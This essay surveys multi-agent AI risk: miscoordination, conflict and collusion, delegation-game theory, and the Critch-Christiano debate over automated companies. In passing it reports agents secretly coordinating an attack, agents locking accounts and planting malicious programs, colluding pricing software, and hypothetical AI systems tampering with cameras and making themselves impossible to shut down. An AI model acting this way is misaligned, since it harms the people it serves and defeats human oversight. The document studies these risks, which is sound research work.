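# Miscoordination, conflict and collusion among AI systems as catastrophic risks

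## How AI systems under control could cause harm together

Multi-agent risks from AI are harms that come from how AI systems interact, rather than from a fault in one of them. Suppose two rival companies fish the same lake. Each puts an AI agent in charge of its boats and tells it to earn as much as it can. Any fish one agent leaves in the water will probably go to the other company, so both agents send their boats out earlier and keep them out longer, and within a few seasons there are no fish. Although both agents did their jobs, both companies are poorer than if both had fished less.

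Something close to this has happened in simulation. Piatti and colleagues built a benchmark called GovSim, in which language models share a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, report that the best of the 15 models tested kept the shared resource from collapse only 54% of the time. (Those were models of 2024, far weaker than today's.)

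In most accounts of AI catastrophe, either somebody uses an AI system to do great harm or an AI system slips out of human control. The lake example fits neither, because the owners meant no harm and either of them could have switched off its agent on any morning. This section examines the claim that a catastrophe could happen in the same way, through interactions among many AI systems that are each under control and used as their owners intended. People who work on AI risk disagree about how to classify this risk. Some want a new category. Others think the two familiar kinds of catastrophe already cover it, or regard interaction as something that makes many other risks worse. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, called it a "catalyst".

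### Agents, principals and control

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts with some independence. For example, an agent would book a flight, while a simpler system would only list the available flights. The boundary between the two is fuzzy, as Hammond and colleagues admit, but its exact position matters little. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

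A multi-agent system is a set of agents whose actions affect one another. One company may have built them as a team, for example to write software together, but ten thousand strangers' agents bidding for the same concert tickets are also a multi-agent system, even though nobody planned it. Such unplanned systems may well become common. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues, 2025) expects a vast economy of agents to arise spontaneously on the current path, with trades at a scale and speed beyond direct human oversight. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) considers it plausible that interactions between agents will outnumber those involving people before anyone understands what makes interactions between agents go well.

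Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to cause. Loss of control is defined less consistently. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, apply the term to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes it as the risk that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", without requiring that control be costly or impossible to regain (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found significant differences between the Code's definition and the one in the previous year's Safety Report, and proposed its own taxonomy.

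The distinction between active and passive loss of control matters more for the lake. In active loss of control, AI systems get round human oversight or oppose it. In passive loss of control, as *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes it, human control wears away as people hand over important decisions because of competitive pressure or because they trust the systems' judgement. In the passive sense, many disasters caused by interactions between AI systems would count as loss of control too, so part of the disagreement about a new category is about what "loss of control" means. The active sense gives a clearer contrast. It refers to AI systems, also called "rogue AI", that act against their principals' wishes and that people cannot correct.

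### Whose good an aligned agent serves

The word "alignment" is also ambiguous. In the narrow sense, which Hammond and colleagues call "thin", an agent is aligned if it acts on the values and preferences of its own principal. In the broad or "thick" sense, it is aligned if it does what is good, or at least what benefits people generally. They think the thin sense has become dominant. Bengio and colleagues write in their glossary that the relevant intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context.

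Were the fishing agents aligned? In the narrow sense, yes. In the broad sense, no, because an agent that did what was good would have left enough fish to breed, or would have approached the other company's agent to propose a quota. So one person can point to the empty lake as proof that aligned agents do harm together, and another can point to it as proof that the agents were never aligned, and the two of them may agree on every fact. It is worth asking which sense a writer has in mind before taking a side on whether alignment is enough to keep people safe. The claim about interaction is most interesting in the narrow sense. In the broad sense it loses much of its content, since agents that all do what is good will avoid most of the disasters that they could have avoided. (Most, because two well-meaning drivers can still swerve into each other.)

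The companies ended up poorer, which raises doubt about even the narrow verdict that their agents served them well. But if one agent had held its boats back while the other carried on, the rival would have taken the spare fish and the cautious company would have ended up poorer still. Game theorists call this position an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium can still leave every agent worse off than if they had all chosen differently.

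The lake example may have more than one equilibrium, though. If the agents could make a deal and each could punish the other for breaking it, restraint might also be stable. Much of the disagreement about AI agents is over how often they will reach that better equilibrium.

The lake is also a mixed-motive situation, meaning that the parties' goals partly overlap. Both companies want the fish to survive, but each wants the bigger share. Hammond and colleagues think virtually all interesting real-world interactions are mixed-motive. In their view, agents that serve their principals well will reproduce the mix of cooperation and competition found in human society, including the opportunities for conflict.

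### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by whether we want the agents to cooperate and, if we do, whether their goals are identical, mixed or opposed.

| Do we want cooperation? | The agents' goals | Name of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Identical | Miscoordination |
| Yes | Mixed | Conflict |
| Yes | Opposed | None |
| No | Makes no difference | Collusion |

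The row without a failure covers situations like a chess match, where one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. No outcome is better for both players than another, so they cannot miss a chance to gain by cooperating.

**Miscoordination** happens when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it because their actions are incompatible. For example, all drivers keeping left and all drivers keeping right are both workable equilibria, but a road with a mix of the two is deadly. Hammond and colleagues tested a similar case with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model. They trained one copy on the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and the other on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear the way in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Because the experimenters chose the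 clashing rules, the result is little evidence of how often such clashes will arise in practice, but it does show that rules that work among drivers who share them can fail when combined.

Agents have the same goal, in the strict sense used here, only if the same outcome would satisfy all of them. Two runners who both want the gold medal have similar goals, but only one of them can win it. Members of a relay team come closer because they win or lose together, though one runner may still care about getting the credit. People seldom share a goal completely, but AI agents can, because a principal can give a hundred of them the same one.

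**Conflict** occurs when agents with partly different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for them. For example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its user pick one later. This suits the user as long as few others do it. If everybody's assistant does it, the restaurants are fully booked but half empty, and both diners and owners are worse off.

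Hammond and colleagues define "conflict" as any outcome in a mixed-motive situation that lies off the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no party can gain unless another loses. Wars and lawsuits usually qualify, because fighting wastes resources that a settlement would have saved. The emptied lake also qualifies, even though nobody in that example is angry, and so does a race between countries to weaken their own laws. These cases make the definition broader than the ordinary meaning of the word, but in one respect it is narrower. If one company's agent had taken every fish that the lake could sustainably yield and left the rival with none, the result could lie on the frontier, in which case it would not count as a conflict, however unfair it was.

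**Collusion** is the reverse problem, in which agents cooperate where people need them to compete or act independently. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues, whose work Hammond and colleagues summarise, found that margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations, at drivers' expense. The definition also covers safety arrangements in which one AI system checks another's work, since the check is useless if the checker cooperates with the system it checks.

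Sources differ on whether collusion has to be secret. Bengio and colleagues define it as secret cooperation, typically to the detriment of others. Hammond and colleagues use the word for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. They do so partly because it is hard to ascribe an intention to a simple pricing program, and because agents can coordinate without exchanging anything a person would recognise as a message.

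The remedy depends on the type of failure. *Institutional AI* (2026) treats miscoordination as a true failure, because the agents miss their own objectives, and recommends common standards and better error handling. In its account, conflict and collusion result from agents pursuing their objectives competently, so better communication standards will not remove the cause. This seems right for collusion but a little too simple for conflict, since the fishing agents pursued their objectives competently and still missed them.

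### What a pure case would have to look like

Real incidents with many agents tend to be mixtures, and a mixture cannot settle whether interaction is dangerous by itself. A pure case has to meet three conditions:

1. Every system did what its principal asked.
2. No principal intended the harm.
3. No single system would have caused it alone.

The first condition rules out loss of control, the second rules out misuse, and the third rules out the ordinary malfunction of one machine. The third resembles criteria used in other work. Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counts among multi-agent risks some hazards that are absent when agents operate individually. Pure cases are a type of what researchers call structural risks, which arise from the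 incentives and connections among many actors, human or artificial, rather than from one actor's fault.

The best-known incidents don't meet the test. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) discusses a group of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though no principal had asked them to. It also covers GTG-1002, a hacking group that split a spying campaign into harmless-looking pieces and had separate Claude agents carry them out. That case was misuse, because the group intended the harm.

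An experiment by Anthropic comes closer to a pure case. The researchers gave three agents the same software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language, without mentioning the other agents. The agents soon mistook one another for saboteurs and responded by locking accounts and planting malicious programs. The orders were harmless but incompatible, as in a pure case. But nobody had asked for malicious programs, and Anthropic itself describes the behaviour as misaligned.

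A more modest experiment from the same Anthropic work is a better example. Agents had to submit jobs to a computer system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Each agent was trying to follow its instructions, and none intended the congestion, which took many agents to produce.

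Even this verdict needs some judgement, because no instruction spells out everything that a principal wants. Anthropic gives the example of "buy me new shoes", which carries unspoken limits on size and price. Perhaps "get these jobs through" also implies "without overloading the system", in which case the agents did not quite do what people asked. The condition about intent can be just as hard to apply. Two station owners may run the same pricing software, but one is misusing it because he installed it in the hope of cartel prices, while the other only wanted to save time on setting prices.

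The third condition is harder to judge when systems share an origin. Two copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so a single flaw can look like a failure of many systems. Anthropic saw this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to cheat although all do better if nobody does. The agents settled on the same strategy and all cheated at the same moment, which reduced their overall rewards. A correlated failure occurs when many systems fail at the same time because they share a model, data or a situation. Some correlated failures involve interaction, as this one did, but a thousand copies of a medical model could all recommend the same wrong dose without ever affecting one another.

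None of the three conditions concerns the size of the harm, but whether a harm is a catastrophe depends on its size. Catastrophe is also separate from loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that even a permanent loss of control would not always end in catastrophe, and the claim about interaction is that catastrophe could happen without loss of control. A workable threshold for catastrophe is deaths in great numbers, or damage that a society would need decades to repair, on the scale of a major war, a pandemic, or the breakdown of power, food or payments across a large country. Human extinction is the extreme end of that range. The emptied lake, the more expensive petrol and the jammed computer fall far below the threshold, as do most of the examples in Hammond and colleagues, who deliberately preferred concrete cases "at a more modest scale" to stories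 of possible catastrophe.

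## The case for a category of its own

People who want a separate category predict that companies, governments and private citizens will soon all have capable agents that deal with one another constantly. Even if alignment research succeeds and every agent faithfully does what its principal wants, the agents may still ruin something that all their principals need, because the principals want different things and each agent serves only one of them. On this view, people could completely solve misuse and loss of control and still not be safe. Hammond and colleagues title one section "Alignment is Not Enough" and describe the risks of interaction as "systematically underappreciated and understudied".

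### How the argument developed

Manheim (2018) made an early version of this case in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers already knew that a single AI system can satisfy its goal as written without doing what its designers intended. For example, a program meant to sort a list returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. Manheim argued that such failures get worse when several systems interact, because every agent relies on a simplified model of the world and other agents are especially hard to capture in one. A poker player has to guess the other players' cards from their bets, knowing that some of the bets may be bluffs.

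Manheim listed five kinds of failure. Three involve an attacker, who might exploit a victim's weaknesses, feed it false data or take over the computer it runs on. The other two can happen among agents that don't intend to harm each other. In a coordination failure, agents with compatible goals still clash. In accidental steering, several agents together push a system further than they expected.

One of Manheim's models of accidental steering can be illustrated with ten agents that all want the same total to be as high as possible. If the total passes 100, all of it counts as a loss instead of a gain. Each agent now contributes 9, for a total of 90. Any one of them could go up to 11 and bring the total to a safe 92, but if all ten do it, the total is 110 and they all lose. Each agent sees only its own contribution, so none of them has an obvious reason to stop.

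Manheim's real-world example of a runaway interaction is two pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book was priced at tens of millions of dollars. Manheim describes the failures up to the time of the paper as "minimally disruptive" and accepts that a single dominant AI is a more important source of existential risk.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) linked interaction among AI systems to human extinction. Critch and Krueger classified situations by how many people and how many AI systems are involved. Most technical safety research dealt with the "single/single" case, one person with one system, and they doubted that this case would last. They argued that once somebody can delegate effectively to one powerful system, outsiders will want a share of the control, the system's makers will want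 to sell copies, and competitors will build their own. They call this the multiplicity thesis. These pressures quickly lead to the "multi/multi" case, in which many people delegate to many systems.

Critch and Krueger call alignment "the first and simplest prerequisite" for bringing highly intelligent systems safely into society, but they also argue that progress on it could do harm. If a breakthrough allows several companies to release powerful agents for different clients, those agents will start to interact before anybody has studied how they interact. Critch and Krueger compare this to a world in which half of all people can suddenly think a thousand times faster. That might accelerate science and diplomacy, but also pollution and attempts to seize power.

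They left open whether people would cope. One hopeful precedent is that countries agreed to protect the ozone layer just 14 years after scientists discovered the danger. But in the First World War, military tactics lagged terribly behind the machine gun. They concluded only that it would be wise to work out the technical problems of the multi/multi case before the world urgently needs the answers.

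Two research agendas from the same year gave the subject more definite problems. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, was an early agenda for a field that mainly studies how to build AI systems that help people and machines cooperate. Jesse Clifton's agenda dealt with cooperation and conflict around transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. As Hammond and colleagues note, Clifton's priority was to describe promising research rather than to explain the risks. There was still little written about how the catastrophe would happen, apart from a short sketch by Critch and Krueger of an economy run by autonomous corporations, which Critch turned into a full story a year later.

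### Critch's story of automated companies

The story in Critch (2021), *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, begins with software that helps managers run their companies. ("Multipolar" means having several powerful actors instead of one.) The software turns out to be able to replace most managers, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another faster than people can follow. Eventually they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside, and their human workers leave with generous retirement packages.

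Goods become so cheap that regulators cannot easily show harm to consumers. By the time people agree that the companies are not serving their long-term interests, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down, and the companies' facilities are too well defended. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines do not.

Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, with banks that automate to keep up, and with software organisations that take over much of the economy within months, but the ending hardly changes. In Critch's view, the competitive pressure to produce matters most, and it makes little difference which company or machine takes which step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going, and it doesn't much matter who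 is in front. Similarly, if somebody aligned or shut down one company in the production web, another could take over its role. Critch therefore recommends both agents that strongly prefer not to push people aside and less intense competition among them.

The story is an imperfect example of a pure case because the companies' true objectives are opaque products of training, and people eventually realise that those objectives are misaligned with human survival. Critics reply that this is just ordinary misalignment in many companies at once.

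In a variant of this story, each company has an automated chief executive that stops to get the board's approval before any major decision. Stopping takes time, and a rival that doesn't stop will win the contract. So each board tells its chief executive to go ahead without asking, although every board would prefer that all companies kept asking. The boards still lose control in the passive sense, through a series of their own decisions, even though the chief executives obey them throughout.

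Each of those boards could fairly blame the others. According to Hammond and colleagues, a 2023 paper by Critch and Stuart Russell frames the risks in terms of delegation to AI systems and the responsibilities of those who delegate.

In 2025 Hammond and colleagues added collusion, which the earlier agendas on cooperation had not covered. (Hammond had already presented the division into miscoordination, conflict and collusion in a talk in December 2023.) They also named seven factors that can lead to these failures:

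- private information
- the way agents are connected in networks
- selection pressures
- runaway feedback
- difficulty in making credible promises
- goals or abilities that emerge only in groups
- new weaknesses in security

Their 13 case studies include three historical episodes and three experiments of their own. This gave the argument much better evidence than it had in 2020, although that evidence is mostly about mechanisms and hardly at all about catastrophe.

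### Why two faithful agents make their principals poorer

The central argument fits in a small table. Suppose two rival boards each have a chief executive who can either hold back, by waiting for approval, or press the board's advantage. In each cell, the first number is what the first board gets and the second is what its rival gets.

| | Rival's agent holds back | Rival's agent presses |
|---|---|---|
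| **First agent holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First agent presses** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival's agent holds back, the first agent earns 4 for its board by pressing and 3 by holding back. If the rival's agent presses, the first agent earns 1 by pressing and nothing by holding back. Pressing is better in both cases, so the agent doesn't need to guess what its rival will do. The rival's agent reasons the same way. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both agents press and each board gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had held back.

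Better alignment would not help, because both agents are already perfectly aligned in the narrow sense that each chooses whatever gives its own board more. If one of them had been slightly misaligned, correcting it would have made the overall outcome worse. For example, if the first agent misread its board's wishes and held back one time in ten while its rival always pressed, the first board would get 0.9 on average and the rival board 1.3, for a total of 2.2. Correcting the first agent would give each board 1, for a total of 2, so the first board would gain 0.1 and the rival board would lose 0.3.

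Agents that cared about both boards would solve the problem. Suppose each agent counts a point for the other board as worth half a point for its own. Holding back is then worth more than pressing, by 4.5 to 4 if the rival holds back and by 2 to 1.5 if the rival presses, so both agents hold back and each board gets 3. Any weight above one third has the same effect. But neither board has a reason to choose such an agent on its own, because a board with a selfish agent gets 4 instead of 3 against a considerate one. The boards face the same dilemma in choosing their agents as the agents face in choosing their actions.

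Changing the situation can also help, even if the agents' alignment stays the same. A fine of more than 1 for pressing would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. If each round has at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another, and each agent threatens to press forever after a betrayal, neither gains by betraying first. Many critics of the argument expect capable agents to arrange such deals without help, and they may be right.

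The example proves that aligning each agent isn't always sufficient, but it doesn't show how often real situations have this payoff structure. If pressing against a restrained rival yielded only 2.5, for instance, two aligned agents could both hold back and neither would have a reason to change.

### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) turned this reasoning into a general theory. A delegation game has several principals, each with one agent, and only the agents act. It consists of two games with the same moves, one scored by what each outcome is worth to the agents and the other by what it is worth to the principals. By comparing the two, the paper separates failures of control, in which an agent does not do what its principal wants, from failures of cooperation, in which the agents work badly together.

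In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a scenic beach road. If a car takes the motorway when its passenger would prefer the beach road, that is a control problem. The cooperation problem is congestion. The motorway is worth 6 points to each car and the beach road 2, but the motorway is worth 3 points less if both cars use it. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 points each. If they split up, they would average 4 points, and tossing a coin to decide which car takes the motorway would give each an expected 4.

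Both kinds of failure can come from wrong preferences or from lack of ability, which gives four measures, each running from 0 to 1. The last column applies them to the two boards.

| Measure | What it tracks | The two boards |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How well an agent's preferences match its principal's | 1 for each |
| Individual capability | How well an agent responds to what the others do | 1 for each |
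| Collective alignment | How similar the agents' preferences are to one another | About 0.11 |
| Collective capability | How well the agents overcome their differences | 0 |

Sourbut and colleagues measure individual alignment by first putting the agent's and principal's payoffs on a common scale, since the same preferences can be expressed in different units, just as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Individual alignment is then 1 minus half the distance between the two sets of payoffs, so identical preferences score 1 and exactly opposite preferences score 0.

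Individual capability is the share of the available gain that an agent secures. If an agent could earn between 0 and 10, given the others' actions, and it earns 8, it scores 0.8.

The measure of collective alignment compares each agent with an imaginary one that wants only the highest total for everybody, and it gives more weight to agents with stronger preferences. The boards score only 0.11, scaled as in the paper's experiments, because the two agents disagree sharply about who should come out ahead.

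Collective capability measures how far the agents get from the worst equilibrium towards the best average they could reach together. For the boards, the worst equilibrium gives an average of 1 and the best average they could reach is 3, so two agents that could guarantee an average of 2 would score 0.5. The score is the same whether they get there by promises, conversation, customs or institutions.

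The main theorem sets a limit on how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the best available. In simplified notation:

principals' loss ≤ misalignment + r × [mistakes + (1 − collective capability) × (best average − worst equilibrium)] + R

The misalignment term is zero when every agent is perfectly aligned and grows as individual alignment falls. "Mistakes" is the extra harm that could result when agents fail to find their best replies. The factor r converts the agents' units into the principals'. R corrects for cases where the agents' goals differ and their payoffs weight some principals more heavily than the principals' own payoffs do.

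For the two boards, the misalignment term is zero, the agents make no mistakes, r is 1 and R is zero, so the limit reduces to (1 − collective capability) × (3 − 1). Collective capability is 0, which makes the limit a loss of 2, exactly what each board loses. Raising collective capability to 0.5 would halve the limit. Work on alignment could not lower it, because the misalignment term is already zero.

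Sourbut and colleagues also prove that any one of the four measures can take any value while the other three stay the same, which means that perfect control guarantees nothing about cooperation. This is weaker support for a separate category than it first appears, because it follows largely from the definitions. They define alignment by the payoffs and capability by how the agents play, so the two can vary separately in theory. In practice, whatever makes an agent individually capable may well make it better at cooperating too.

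When the agents' preferences differ, perfect scores on the other three measures guarantee only that no principal could gain without another losing, not that the principals get the highest total benefit. For example, if one agent's payoffs exaggerate how much its principal has at stake, the agents may cooperate perfectly on a plan that favours that principal too much.

Sourbut and colleagues checked their results on randomly generated games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one measure at a time, usually holding the others at 0.9, and the principals did better as each measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capability in these games, which the researchers attribute to the ease of coordinating when there are so few outcomes. Better alignment therefore usually helps in small random games, unlike in the boards' example, which had to be chosen carefully to make alignment useless.

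The attempt to estimate the measures from behaviour may matter more in practice. An observer has to watch agents act alone to tell how capable each one is, and in a group to tell how well they would cooperate. If that is right, even very thorough tests of single agents would miss some of what matters.

### Can agents with nearly the same goals still fail completely?

The two boards disagree sharply, so their failure may not be surprising. Hammond and colleagues make a much bolder claim, that even capable, aligned agents with "arbitrarily similar objectives" may produce "arbitrarily disastrous outcomes". They cite, among other works, the paper on delegation games, which proves a version of this claim using a puzzle called the Traveller's Dilemma.

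In a common version of the puzzle, an airline loses two travellers' identical suitcases. Each traveller has an agent that must claim a whole number of dollars between 2 and 100, without consulting the other agent. The airline pays each traveller the lower of the two claims, plus $2 for the traveller whose agent claimed less and minus $2 for the one whose agent claimed more. If the claims are equal, each traveller receives the amount claimed.

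If both agents claim 100, both travellers get $100. But an agent that expects the other to claim 100 can claim 99 and get $101. The other agent, expecting this, does better by claiming 98, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both to claim 2, which leaves each traveller with $2 even though their interests are almost the same. Both benefit when the lower claim is high, and their interests conflict only over who gets the small bonus.

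The effect grows with the range of possible claims. The table below uses Sourbut and colleagues' measure of collective alignment. The last column shows the distance between the best joint result and the actual one, as a share of the range of payoffs.

| Game | Collective alignment | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| The two boards | 0.11 | 50% |
| Suitcases, claims up to $100 | 0.92 | 97% |
| Suitcases, claims up to $1,000 | 0.99 | 99.7% |

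So the claim is mathematically true. The agents' goals can become arbitrarily close while the loss approaches 100%. But the proof needs several assumptions, some of which are doubtful for real agents.

The agents must have no way to make a deal. If they could sign a binding agreement to claim 100, the problem would vanish. They must also chase very small gains. An agent that claims 100 when the other does too is only a dollar short of the best possible result, and it has secured about 99% of the available gain. Agents that were content with 98% could stay at 100 indefinitely. Most sensible people would probably claim something near 100 as well. (A little carelessness isn't always so helpful, though. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some other games, small mistakes can turn a perfect result into nearly the worst one.)

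The agents must also have many options. The travellers lose their money through a long series of small temptations, each of which costs them about a dollar. With only two options each, agents with nearly the same goals would lose very little in this way. Sourbut and colleagues give a two-option game with an almost total loss, but it is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agents' interests clash.

Finally, "disastrous" in the proof means disastrous compared with other possible results of the same game. The travellers lose $98 each, and the proof would still hold if the payments were in pennies. An argument for catastrophic risk must also show that real agents will play such games with food, power or weapons at stake. The proof does establish that making agents' goals more similar doesn't guarantee safety, which matters because giving them nearly the same goals is an obvious suggestion.

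### What belongs in the category

Hammond and colleagues exclude from their scope any risk that one AI system could cause in essentially the same way. This excludes even alignment, because a single agent can be misaligned with its principal. The two boards clearly fall within this scope, since neither agent could cause the bad result if it were the only one.

The test distinguishes risks from many systems from risks from one, but some risks that pass it are also misuse. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, Jones and colleagues combined a powerful model that refused harmful requests with a weaker model that had fewer safeguards. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time at writing code with deliberate security holes, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. This risk passes the test because it takes two models, but it is also misuse if an attacker combines them.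 Hammond and colleagues can accept this overlap because they set out to map every risk that changes when there are many agents. Anyone who wants to define a third route to catastrophe, beside misuse and loss of control, needs the stricter conditions for a pure case.

The strongest reason to treat at least some of these risks separately may be a claim that Hammond and colleagues make in a footnote. They expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. If two agents want exactly the same thing and can talk, one can announce what it will do and the other can adapt, since neither has a reason to lie. But Hammond and colleagues warn that greater capability may worsen conflict and collusion, because in those cases the agents' goals are at odds with the result people want. A more capable agent can find more ways to press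 its advantage, including ways around the technical, legal and social barriers that used to constrain its principal. If they are right, ordinary progress in AI will not remove the risks of conflict and collusion, and could increase them even if alignment keeps pace.

But "capability" covers two different things here. In the terms of the delegation games, better individual capability makes agents more reliable at finding their own best replies, which for the two boards means pressing. Better collective capability would get them out of the trap. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that AI could help with this by searching for compromises, monitoring agreements or acting as a mediator. They doubt this would end conflict, though, since agents able to settle our disputes may have more complicated disputes of their own, just as adults can stop children from fighting but still fight among themselves.

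## The case that misuse and loss of control already cover it

Critics of a separate category for these risks accept that AI agents could do terrible harm together. But they expect that in any realistic disaster, either someone will have intended the harm or some of the agents will have failed the people they worked for. If so, preventing misuse and aligning each agent with its principal would be enough to avert these disasters, and a new category might draw researchers away from that more important work.

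### Would an aligned agent see the disaster coming?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected to Critch's story of the automated companies soon after it appeared in 2021. In that story the companies keep producing until they use up the water and oxygen that people need. Christiano asked why a company would do this if it were aligned with its shareholders, who also need water and oxygen. He argued that an aligned company would automate and expand as fast as its rivals, but then spend its wealth on what its shareholders wanted. If drinking water ran short, it would try as hard to secure water as it had to secure electricity for its factories.

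Christiano also asked why an aligned chief executive would not tell the board where things were heading. The outcome is terrible for all the boards, so every chief executive that serves its board has a reason to warn it.

Critch replied with the variant in which boards tell their chief executives to stop waiting for approval. A chief executive might well warn its board that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board permits each step, and the company gradually drifts away from what the board wants.

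Christiano considers that chief executive plainly misaligned. If an assistant keeps its employer happy from day to day while knowing that its actions will kill the employer, that is exactly the kind of failure alignment researchers are trying to prevent.

Part of this disagreement is about whether alignment is a matter of degree. Critch thinks it is, and that real systems may score very high but never perfectly. He warns against treating a very high score as a perfect one. Suppose each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going against the owner's interests. Over 10,000 decisions, the chance that none of them does is about 37%, and over a million decisions it is practically zero. But these errors matter only if the damage lasts or builds up. An agent that noticed and corrected its mistakes could make many of them safely.

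They also disagree about how much companies would gain by neglecting people. Christiano thinks they would gain very little, because looking after people costs a rich economy almost nothing. Suppose owners on average reinvest 99% of their income, while one owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs. Christiano estimates that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (If wealth simply grows in proportion to the share reinvested, the fall is only about 31%.) Even with half the original share, the owner would be 5,000 times as rich.

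Critch accepts that the cost is small in the long run but expects the danger to come earlier. In one of Critch's examples, two countries both want to preserve human values, but a group in one of them that cares mostly about efficiency gradually gains influence. Each step is too small to alarm anyone into negotiating. Eventually that country threatens to dominate the other, which lets a similar group take over its own economy to keep up.

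Christiano was not convinced that the ruthless group would win, since people who care about human welfare can also invest for the future. He also did not see why ruthless firms in the two countries would help each other. An American manufacturer that gave its best methods to Chinese competitors would lose business to them. Critch answered that groups with simple, shared values may find it easier to cooperate. That seems doubtful for companies that each want the largest profit for themselves, because their goals are similar but not shared.

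Governments would also have a strong reason to step in. A few major powers have legal authority over most of the leading AI companies. If their AI advisers were honest, the leaders of those countries would learn that they and everyone else were about to die. That is a more pressing reason to cooperate than climate change has given them, and closer to nuclear powers' reason for not attacking one another. However, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* includes another version of its story, in which countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and boom, so countries with strict rules either relax them or lose influence. By the time people ask their governments to shut the companies down, doing so would mean civil war.

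In 2021, Critch gave rough personal estimates of at least a 10% chance that competing cultures will give up control in this way until humanity dies out this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single system. Critch noted that both estimates had fallen over the previous three years.

Christiano seems to have the stronger argument about the original story, because the companies' behaviour in it is hard to explain unless they are misaligned. But foresight alone would not prevent every disaster of this kind. The agents of the two rival boards in the earlier payoff example can foresee the bad result and still produce it, because neither can prevent it alone. Avoiding it requires a deal, and Christiano accepts that an aligned agent isn't automatically good at bargaining. People could ask aligned agents to design better bargainers, but those would have to be ready before the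 disaster happened.

### Is an agent aligned if it helps to cause a disaster?

An agent that helps empty a lake or start a war is not aligned in the broad sense. Some critics conclude that every disaster among AI agents is an alignment failure and so needs no category of its own.

The conclusion follows only because of how "aligned" is defined. If it means that things turn out well, aligned agents can't cause disasters, but researchers still have to find out what makes real AI systems dangerous. Christiano also dislikes this definition, and thinks AI could cause or worsen risks of extinction even if every system were trying to do what its operators wanted.

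A more practical version of the argument is that developers could build agents that serve their principals but refuse to take part in certain harms, much as a lawyer works for a client but should not lie to the court. A fishing agent might refuse to take the last breeding fish, even if its owner told it to. Such agents could prevent many disasters without being perfectly benevolent.

But honesty doesn't put lawyers at a serious disadvantage, partly because the same rules bind opposing lawyers. If only some fishing agents had scruples, owners who wanted more fish would choose the agents that had none. The proposal therefore works best if a law or an agreement among developers covers all the agents. In that case, people have solved the interaction problem by dealing with the whole group.

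It can also be hard for an agent to know when to refuse. For example, a million people might have AI agents managing their savings at a bank that is in trouble. If one agent moves its owner's money to a safer bank, it does no noticeable harm and may save the owner from ruin. But if all of them do it on the same afternoon, the bank collapses, and perhaps other banks with it. A well-meaning agent or person could reasonably decide either way.

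Christiano's own disaster story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, suggests a more useful test, which is whether a system takes particular actions that it can easily tell its operators would not want. The story appeared shortly after Critch's and resembles it in many ways. In it, AI systems make events look good to people afterwards, for example by tampering with cameras to show cheerful pictures, while people lose their say over what really happens. Christiano counts each of these systems as misaligned because it takes such actions.

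This test applies to individual decisions, so it doesn't make every bad outcome an alignment failure by definition. The agent that moves its owner's savings passes because its owner wants it to do that, while the systems that tamper with the cameras fail. The chief executive that stops asking for approval is harder to classify, since its board told it to stop but would be horrified by the result. Much of the disagreement between Critch and Christiano is about cases like this one.

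### If people want to fight, are people to blame?

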